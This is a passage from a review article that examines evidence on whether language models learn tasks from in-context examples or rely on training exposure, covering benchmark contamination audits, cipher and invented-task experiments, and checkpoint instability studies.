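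| Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 (+7.6) | 72.6 → 77.9 (+5.3) | 77.2 → 80.2 (+3.0) | 80.8 → 85.0 (+4.2) |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 (+2.2) | 52.8 → 62.3 (+9.5) | 25.9 → 26.1 (+0.2) | 37.1 → 36.6 (−0.5) |
| WinoGrande, resolving a reference (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 (+1.8) | 61.3 → 62.5 (+1.2) | 53.4 → 53.1 (−0.3) | 63.5 → 63.5 (0.0) |

On both sets of reviews, every model did better with the reversible cipher. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gaps were mostly close to zero, and OLMo's scores were barely above chance. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50, as one would expect if the model were learning the code, but it did not grow in this way on the other two datasets.

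Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B model under both ciphers, but the gap between the two ciphers was no larger for the 70B model. With abstract labels, by contrast, learning increased strongly with model size. One possible reason is that a cipher is harder to learn. It replaces a large part of the vocabulary, and most substitutes appear only a few times in the prompt, while abstract labels require the model to learn only a few new names.

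A small gap is therefore hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues argue that it is not evidence of weak learning, since the cipher makes the task much harder than the original. The gap also depends on how much of the vocabulary they replaced. On Amazon reviews it was largest at about 40 to 60%, because fewer replacements leave little to decode and more make the text almost unreadable.

The gap also does not show that a model deciphered anything. If "river" appears in several positive reviews, a model could link "river" directly to "positive" without working out that it stands for "great". This would be a simpler kind of learning from the prompt. Fang and colleagues looked for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B by reading off which words its later layers favoured. As the model saw more cases of a reversible substitution, it came to rank the substitute above the original word where the substitute appeared.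 The irreversible cipher produced no such trend. These results show that the model learned to expect the substitute, though the researchers call the evidence weak.

Finally, a cipher only disguises a familiar task. Once a model has linked the substitutes to their meanings, it still has to judge a review. Fang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate learning from retrieval perfectly, because a model relies on its training to understand any prompt.

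### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

All these experiments treat a model's response to altered examples as fairly stable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that this response can change abruptly during training. They used six probes to test checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). In most of the probes, a tempting pattern points to one answer and the task to another.

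| Probe | Source of the temptation | Test question | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Usual meaning of the labels, which the examples reverse | Sentiment of "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Every example has the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a. What is a? | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | The example answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
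| Plausible answers | Every example is obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A quick guess (no examples given) | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona questions | None built in, but the examples give scattered facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | None set in advance | The figure's real doctor |

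On a version of the successive-answers probe, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred on the other probes and in both families. With about 90 facts about a person in the prompt, OLMo3-32B named the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions that depended on the person's identity swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

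The drop to zero is far too large for sampling error. The probe has 494 test sums, which gives a standard error of under 2 points at 81%, and the researchers averaged over four random draws of demonstrations. They also checked several other explanations:

- **Noisy tests in general.** Scores on ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge, stayed steady throughout training.
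- **Answers in the wrong format.** On every probe except the persona questions, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model could not fail by writing something unreadable.
- **A misleading all-or-nothing score.** The swings remained when they measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
- **Jitter from single training steps.** One further step of training barely changed the model's probabilities, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

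These checks make measurement error an unlikely explanation for the swings, but they do not establish the cause. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for copying patterns and circuits for doing the task compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected to favour either copying or doing the task. Each selection steadied the model in the intended direction, whereas its behaviour kept swinging when the text was chosen at random.

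Larger models answered correctly more often than smaller ones after the same amount of training text, which agrees with the earlier findings on size, but they had no advantage for the same amount of computation. The studies of reversed and abstract labels mostly tested the finished version of each model. Their overall trends hold across several model families and are unlikely to be due to when training happened to stop, but a single model's result could have been different if training had stopped slightly earlier or later.

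Later training does not necessarily erase such differences. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training that did well on the probes and one saved after 4.9 trillion that did badly. After both received the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

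The steady scores on ordinary datasets matter most for interpreting few-shot tests. In the first version of the study, models scored 80 to 100% throughout training on sentiment and topic datasets when the examples had correct labels. When the labels were reversed, the models alternated between following the examples and ignoring them. A model can therefore score well with correct labels whether or not it follows the examples, and a stable score does not mean that it uses them consistently.

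A good result on one altered dataset does not guarantee a good result on another. Across OLMo3's checkpoints, success with reversed labels on short film reviews correlated only 0.43 with success on longer ones. The correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was below 0.1. Paraphrased versions of the same reviews gave closely matching results, so the behaviour seems to depend on features of the texts, such as how many obviously happy or sad words they contain.

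## Evidence from training data and release dates

Researchers can search a model's training text for a task or its test items, instead of inferring from the model's answers whether it had already learned the task. When the training text is secret, they can compare the model's performance on datasets published before and after its training cut-off, the date at which that text ends.

### The GPT-3 audit

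OpenAI's researchers knew that GPT-3's web text might contain benchmark items. They tried to delete matching passages before training, but a bug left many in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore tried to measure the effect of the remaining overlap. They flagged a test item if it shared a run of words with any training document. The run was usually 13 words, but could be as short as 8 for benchmarks with short items and was 2 for anagrams. They then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged "clean" items with its score on all items.

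The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. The table shows few-shot results for some ordinary and some suspicious cases.

| Benchmark | Task | Items flagged | Score, all items | Score, flagged items | Score, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 17% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
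| Winograd | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| PIQA | Choose a sensible way to do a household job | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Anagrams (easier set) | Unscramble a word | 7% | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |

A contamination flag did not always mean that GPT-3 had seen the answer. For DROP, the training text contained the source passages but not the questions or answers. The flagged anagrams were mostly trivial, such as "kayak = kayak". LAMBADA seemed to have a lot of genuine contamination, yet GPT-3 scored almost the same on the unflagged examples as on the full dataset.

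Contamination was harder to rule out for Winograd and PIQA. The training text contained 132 of the Winograd problems, in a different format. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower on the clean items, but there were only 109 of them, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the fall could be due to chance. On PIQA, the gap of over 10 points between flagged and clean items is too large for chance. The researchers doubted that memorisation was the cause, because a model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall. The question writers had copied from web pages, and the copied items may have been easier. The researchers could not prove this, so they marked both results as possibly contaminated.

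The audit's main limit is that clean items may differ from flagged ones in difficulty, and easier clean items could hide a benefit from memorisation. The researchers thought this unlikely because so many differences were close to zero. A search for identical wording also misses reworded and translated copies, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes can affect scores too. The search covered only test items, so it would not have shown whether GPT-3 had been trained on thousands of other labelled film reviews.

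Deliberate contamination gives a cleaner test of cause and effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training text, between 4 and 144 times each, and left out 10,000 other questions for comparison. After much further training, a significant benefit remained for questions repeated 4 or 144 times, but not for those repeated 12 or 36 times. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. An earlier experiment of this kind, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used only exact copies and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for larger models.

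### Fresh copies of a benchmark

Another way to detect item contamination is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. The problems match those in GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answer.

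People found the two sets about equally hard, solving an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. When asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five, people succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two models whose training text predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Every model received five demonstrations from GSM8K's training set. Accuracy fell by up to about 8 points on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

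Leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers removed test questions more carefully, or because the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. A model can also be both contaminated and capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

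*Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that such a drop could also come from imperfect matching, or from a model adapting too closely to GSM8K's style. More importantly, GSM1k contains new items from an old task, so a model that scores equally well on both sets has not just memorised GSM8K's answers, but it may have trained on many thousands of similar word problems.

Later tests have used altered versions of familiar items instead of new ones. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran it and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

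### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports more direct evidence from ordinary few-shot prompts. The researchers gave four Chinese base models several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options or passage, and the reference answer all matched. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the items with their reference solutions, and even repeated one problem's misspelling of "example" as "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

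They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 points or less.

The GPT-3 audit excluded suspect items from the calculation instead of marking them wrong, and this choice makes a large difference. The last column below applies the same method to ERNIE, using the published percentages.

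| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items counted as wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 87 |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it did not recite. It may have been able to solve such problems without memorising them, or it may have memorised these items without reciting them. Counting leaked items as wrong gives a pessimistic score, since a model might have solved some of them even without having seen them. Leaving them out gives an optimistic score if some leaks went undetected.

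The method can also count an item as memorised when the model inferred it. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that receives one sentence can often guess the other. The four models each reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of its items, and the researchers did not treat these as leaks.

Developers have begun to abandon some tests because their contents have leaked into training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting one software-engineering benchmark in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact problem details for some tasks.

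### Common and rare numbers

Arithmetic seems to offer a way round contamination, because a tester can easily generate sums that are unlikely to appear on the web. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit additions in the few-shot setting. OpenAI's researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 additions in the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

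Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted single numbers instead of whole sums. They used three open models with up to 6 billion parameters, whose training text is public, and questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They counted how often each first number occurred in the training text and computed the model's accuracy on all questions that began with it. Their measure, the performance gap, is

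gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the rarest 10%

If a model correctly answers 85% of questions containing the most common numbers and 15% of those containing the rarest, the gap is 70 points. A model that had learned a general method for multiplication should have a gap near zero. The table shows results for GPT-J, the largest of the three models. For the time conversions, the researchers ranked questions by how often the number appeared near the unit in the training data.

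| Task | 2 demonstrations: accuracy (gap) | 16 demonstrations: accuracy (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 (77.6) | 40.9 (73.3) |
| Addition | 88.2 (16.8) | 88.6 (16.4) |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 3.1 (14.1) | 11.0 (39.6) |
| Addition written as "#" | 7.8 (18.1) | 26.2 (38.5) |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 (58.0) | 42.8 (80.1) |
| Decades to years | 76.5 (38.8) | 100.0 (0.0) |

The "#" tasks come closest to testing learning from the prompt, since only the demonstrations show whether the symbol means "plus" or "times". GPT-J added well when the question said "plus", but with 16 demonstrations of "#" it got only about a quarter of the additions right. Its correct answers were again mostly on common numbers.

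The size of the gap depends partly on accuracy. A model that gets everything right, as GPT-J did with decades, has no gap, and a model that gets almost everything wrong has little room for one. A gap that grows with more demonstrations may therefore only mean that the model's accuracy has risen from near zero.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 search was too narrow because it looked for whole sums, while a model's accuracy can depend on much simpler patterns. They do not claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers. Common numbers below 100 are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training text, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar numbers.

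Frequency might also affect how well a model represents a number, rather than whether it has a general method for arithmetic. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that imprecise representations of numbers explained a large share of a model's errors in simple arithmetic, and that correcting the representations reduced those errors. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links the frequency of terms in training text to how simply a model represents facts about them. A model could therefore have a general method for adding and still make more mistakes with numbers it represents poorly.

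Word frequency does not matter for every task. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and the errors models made when counting its letters. Errors rose mainly with the number of letters and with repeated letters.

The two arithmetic results are therefore compatible. GPT-3 could not have looked up most of its three-digit sums, but this does not show that it had learned a method that works equally well for all numbers. GPT-J's gap shows that its skill is uneven, but not where that skill came from.

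### Looking for tasks the model has already seen

All these studies look for particular items or numbers. Li and Flanigan instead looked for task contamination, meaning other examples of the same task in the training data. They combined four methods to test 12 models on 16 classification datasets. Five of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and seven were open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

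| Method | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data inspection | Search the training text for examples of the task | Misses examples in an unexpected format |
| Task example extraction | Ask the model to write examples of the task | Works only with models that follow instructions |
| Membership inference | Check whether the model's output matches the dataset word for word | Works only when the answer is free text, not a label |
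| Chronological analysis | Compare datasets released before and after the cut-off | Old and new datasets may differ in other ways |

Li and Flanigan describe the first three as precise but likely to miss much of the contamination, and the last as likely to catch contamination but also to produce false positives.

The chronological analysis compared each model's score with the majority baseline, the score from always giving a dataset's most common label. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 involved a dataset released before the model's cut-off and 56 involved one released after it. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on datasets released before their cut-off, both zero-shot and few-shot.

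The other methods gave mixed results. Li and Flanigan searched the data used to fine-tune two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both based on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained 8 examples of film-review labelling, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 14.6 points on that task. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of judging whether one text implies another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA by 10.6 points on that task. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which the search found no examples.

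When asked to write task examples, the two newest GPT-3 models could do so for all nine of the datasets from before 2021. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Li and Flanigan did not require the examples to match the real ones, and a capable model might make up a labelled film review from the instruction alone. The results also conflicted with those from searching the training data. The search found film-review examples in Alpaca's data, but Alpaca did not produce any when asked.

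The membership inference test used Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. The models received no description of the database, so a query with exactly the right table names suggested that the model had seen the dataset. Models that reproduced more queries exactly also scored higher when they did receive the description. The paper's text gives this correlation as R = 0.88, but a figure caption gives R² = 0.88, so exact matches would account for either 77% or 88% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is strong either way, but it does not show how much memory helped, because a more capable model might both remember more and write better queries.

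Li and Flanigan took 56 pairs of a model and a newer dataset, and removed the 5 in which the model could write examples of the task, a sign of contamination. The model scored significantly above the majority baseline, either zero-shot or few-shot, in only one of the remaining 51. In that pair, an early GPT-3 model given demonstrations scored 52.9% on judging the sentiment of news sentences, where the baseline was 39.7%.

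### How much the 51 pairs can show

If this result held generally, most few-shot success would come from familiar tasks. But the 51 pairs mostly test weak models. The dates and results that Li and Flanigan list show that only 7 pairs involve the three strongest models, and those 7 cover only three datasets. The other 44 involve the two earliest GPT-3 models and the small open models.

Many of the failures may come from answers in the wrong form rather than from a failure to learn. On film reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, one open model scored 5.4% zero-shot and 1.7% with demonstrations, probably because most of its outputs did not count as valid labels. The same probably applies to GPT-3's zero-shot scores of 0% on WiC. Several open models also scored below 5% on the news-sentiment datasets. If so, comparing models with the majority baseline partly measures whether they can produce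 an answer in the right form.

To control for task difficulty, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models and showed that the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the rest had no relation to release date (R² = 0.001). But a task can be easy to learn from thousands of examples and hard to learn from a few. Some of the newer datasets cover subjects more unusual than film reviews, such as legal wills, statements by the US central bank and questions with false assumptions. Only seven of the datasets date from 2021 or later, so one or two unusual datasets can change the result.

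Release dates are also imperfect evidence of exposure. Li and Flanigan note that the creators of the central-bank dataset had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and that OpenAI may have used their queries to update its models. A new dataset can also contain an old task. News sentiment is close to review sentiment, which the models had certainly been exposed to, yet many of them still failed on the news task.

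Instruction tuning is a rival explanation for the improvement of later models in the GPT-3 series. Li and Flanigan reply that between two successive versions, performance rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones. This is true of the zero-shot scores, which fell on five of the seven newer datasets, but few-shot scores rose on five of the seven. Some of those datasets appeared before the later version's cut-off, but the few-shot results do not support a general decline.

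Li and Flanigan's result is therefore good evidence that early models' scores on famous datasets overstated their ability on less familiar ones, but much weaker evidence about the way capable models respond to new tasks.

### Release dates and newer models

Later studies have tested stronger models on old and new material, though mostly to look for familiar items rather than familiar tasks. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined whether a fall in scores after the training cut-off is a reliable sign of contamination. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, then tested eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Scores rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cut-off.

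The researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. The models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after the cut-off. Three older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a larger drop after the cut-off, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on similar questions based on the papers from an earlier study. A decline that earlier researchers had found on a set of programming problems also disappeared when a model rewrote the problems without changing the solutions.

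Contamination can be present even when scores do not decline. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. For fill-in questions, the source paper ranked first among the sampled documents 77.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for rewritten questions. The model had been trained on the papers in both cases, but its answers to the rewritten questions drew less directly on them.

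Other comparisons by date also disagree:

- **Programming.** *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cut-off but only 32.8% of later ones. In Scala, its success rate dropped by about 14 points, to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are less common in training text, it stayed low throughout.
- **Forecasting.** *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before their cut-off. They had probably read the outcomes, so this shows exposure to answers rather than to the task.
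- **Research tasks.** *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, found no consistent advantage on older papers for agents using o4-mini or GPT-5 once it grouped tasks by difficulty.
- **Word puzzles.** *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129).

The pattern fits the idea that dates matter most when a question resembles its source or asks for a fact. None of these studies repeats Li and Flanigan's comparison on new classification tasks. Also, a task such as writing Java programs is familiar even when the problem is new, so a steady score across dates does not show that a model would do well on a new kind of task.

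### Withholding whole families of tasks

Experimenters can control exposure more directly by choosing which tasks a model trains on. In 2021, researchers at Google sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. They withheld one group at a time, trained the model FLAN on written instructions for the others, and tested it on the withheld group. FLAN showed its zero-shot advantage over GPT-3 in these tests. Instruction training improved performance on withheld groups only in large models, and worsened it in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

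T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from an open research collaboration, appeared the same year. Its developers withheld four types of task from training, including judging whether one text implies another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 withheld datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) extended the design to prompts that also contain demonstrations. It collected more than 1,600 tasks with written definitions, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on some categories of task, and tested it on others. The model outscored OpenAI's InstructGPT by over 9 points, and its performance on withheld tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that small models needed many training rules before they could handle new ones.

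These experiments show that practice on some kinds of task can improve performance on others. However, the withheld tasks may not have been new to the models, because the developers withheld them only from the instruction training. Each model had already learned to predict text from large collections that included web pages, and these may well have contained examples of the same tasks. Training on other instructions may have taught the models mainly to use skills they already had. The boundaries between task families are also uncertain, since deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one implies the other.

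Stronger control requires removing the task from the original training text. *Nothing from Something* describes doing this for arithmetic by filtering out text that mentions numbers or arithmetic symbols. To check the filter, the researchers trained a second model on the same amount of unfiltered text, and it predicted arithmetic problems significantly better than the model trained on filtered text. A program can easily find numbers and symbols, but film reviews and logical implication have no such markers, so nobody could be as confident of removing every example of them from web text.

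## Invented tasks shown by example

A tester who cannot remove a familiar task from a model's training text can invent an unfamiliar one. A made-up rule leaves the model little to rely on except the demonstrations, whereas a cipher only disguises an existing task. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on invented tasks in 2020, and later studies have used made-up rules about strings, mazes and arithmetic.

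### Scrambled words and made-up words

Each of GPT-3's five scrambling tasks distorted English words in a different way, and the model had to recover the original. The researchers used the 10,000 most common words of 5 to 14 letters and put 100 demonstrations in each few-shot prompt. The table shows the percentage of words the largest model recovered.

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | 100 examples |
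|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters kept | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letters kept | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

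The researchers concluded that GPT-3 appeared to learn these tasks at test time, because it could rarely do them without examples and such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in its training text. They could not confirm that the training text didn't include them.

But the zero-shot scores may have been low only because the instruction did not make the task clear to GPT-3. All five tasks used the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word". This is misleading for the task with inserted symbols, where the letters are already in order and the model only has to remove the symbols. A single example shows what the task is, and it raised the score on that task by 37 points.

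The next 99 examples added another 22 points, which is harder to explain this way. On Romanian translation, a familiar task, 63 extra examples had added less than a point. The continued rise on scrambled words therefore suggests that the model learned something from the prompt, though the extra examples may also have made it more certain of a task it had already identified. Two further tests, neither included in the published results, would help separate these explanations. One would state each distortion exactly in a zero-shot prompt, and the other would pair the scrambled words with wrong answers, as Min and colleagues did with labels.

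Reversal was the hardest task for GPT-3, although its rule is one of the simplest. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so its input is not usually split into letters. It may have inferred the rule from 100 examples but been unable to apply it. Inserted symbols probably break a word into much smaller tokens, which could be why removing them was the easiest task. The scores therefore depend on both inferring the rule and handling spelling.

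The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 could use a word it had never seen. The prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a type of Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." When the prompt said that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model produced "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The prompt already contained definitions and sentences for other invented words, which made the format clear. All five of GPT-3's sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers left none out, but five sentences only illustrate the ability and don't provide an accuracy score.

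GPT-3 learned only a new name from the prompt here, since it already knew how people write about instruments and swords. The test therefore resembles the one in which larger models learned to label negative reviews "foo".

### A definition of learning and nine tasks to test it

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) started from a definition in learning theory and then ran one of the largest tests of this kind. Suppose a learner f has seen examples from one source. By de Wynter's definition, it has learned the task if its error stays low on a dataset E from any other source of the same kind of input:

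Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must get at least 90% of items right on at least 95% of datasets. De Wynter's definition adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning but is stricter, because the usual PAC guarantee covers only new items from the same source as the examples. The definition does not require the learner to change its weights, so a model with a prompt can count as a learner, and experiments can test whether it meets the standard.

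De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with 0 to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. Some prompts contained only examples. Others added a description of the rule, the program that generated the items, worked reasoning steps, or an instruction that the model had refined using labelled data. Another set replaced the description with random words.

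Parity is the simplest of the nine tasks. The label is 1 if a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of zeros, and 0 otherwise. A shortened examples-only prompt might look like this:

```
0110: 1
1011: 0
0001: 0
0101:
```

The right answer is 1, because "0101" has two zeros. But the three examples also fit another rule, that the label is 1 if the string reads the same backwards, which would give 0. A learner needs more examples to tell the two rules apart. Similar strings also help little, since changing a single character reverses the answer. The strings in the study had about 18 characters, and unless the prompt asked for reasoning steps, the model had to answer without writing out a count.

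With 100 examples, the four models averaged 80% on parity whether the instruction was an improved one or made of random words, so the examples alone were enough to reach that score. Chance was 50%, and the highest expected score was 95% because de Wynter had mislabelled 5% of the items to expose memorisation.

The table gives the best average across models for each task, with the number of examples that produced it. The last column gives the best result from three simple classifiers, which de Wynter trained on 2,000 examples for five of the tasks. The averages for reversal, stack and Hamiltonian path leave out models whose prompts or answers exceeded length limits.

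| Task | What the model must decide | Best average (examples) | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 (50) | 87 |
| Hamiltonian path | Does a path visit every point of a network once? | 89 (100) | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is the stated final balance right? | 81 (10) | 84 |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80 (100) | 95 |
| Maze, complete | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 77 (100) | – |
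| Stack | Do the operations produce the stated result? | 73 (50) | 72 |
| Maze, solve | Do the moves lead from start to exit? | 63 (50) | – |
| Reversal | Is the second half the first half backwards? | 61 (100) | 72 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 16 (5) | – |

Scores on seven of the nine tasks peaked at 50 or 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests use. De Wynter took this as evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough. But 100 was the largest number in the study, so scores that peaked there might have kept rising with more.

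Some of the improvement also came from learning how to answer. On the maze-completion task, prompts with two examples and no instruction averaged 9%, far below chance, so most of the answers must have been unreadable, which de Wynter counted as wrong. With 100 examples, the average rose to 77%. When de Wynter left out unreadable answers, the average for examples-only prompts across all tasks and numbers of examples rose from 43% to 53%.

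The simple classifiers did better than the models' average in about half of the comparisons, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while the models were given at most 100. The best single model beat the classifier on every task except parity, where a small neural network reached the 95% ceiling. Parity is usually very hard for such networks to learn, so the generated strings may have contained clues that were easier to learn than the number of zeros.

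### Similar tasks and unfamiliar items

De Wynter argues that a general learner should do about equally well on tasks of equal formal complexity. A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in. To compute parity, for example, it needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every zero. Such a machine can solve both pattern matching and the maze task with the full path, yet the models averaged 94% on pattern matching and 63% on the maze.

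The gap between the maze and pattern-string scores is weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it first seems. The maze items averaged more than 400 characters and the pattern strings about 40, and following a path through a drawing is quite unlike searching for six letters. Two tasks can belong to the same formal class and still differ greatly in difficulty. The gap does show that a high score on one invented task is a poor guide to the score on another.

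To test the definition's central requirement, de Wynter built five test sets for each task, keeping the rule the same but moving the items step by step away from the source of the examples. For example, the average string in pattern matching grew from 40 to 179 characters. Accuracy fell with distance, and prompts with worked reasoning lost the most. A line fitted to their scores had a slope of −1.4, against −0.4 for prompts with only examples. The simple classifiers also got worse on distant items in every task but parity, so this weakness is not unique to language models.

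Another result adds to the doubt about what GPT-4o learned from the examples. It did as well, or slightly better, when every demonstration had the same label as when the labels were mixed. A model that works out a rule by comparing the two kinds of item should do worse when it sees only one. Many prompts also described the rule, which could explain part of this, but the pattern was the same when prompts contained only examples.

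*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (ICLR 2026) concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The evidence supports this for the four models studied. It gives much weaker support to the paper's broader claim that all models that generate one token at a time share this weakness, because the study left out reasoning models.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

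De Wynter's classifiers had 20 times as many examples as the models. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by giving both methods the same examples. They taught artificial languages, each defined by a grammar, to 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. In one language, digits come in small blocks such as "3 1", "8 7" and "6 5", and the grammar determines which blocks can follow each other.

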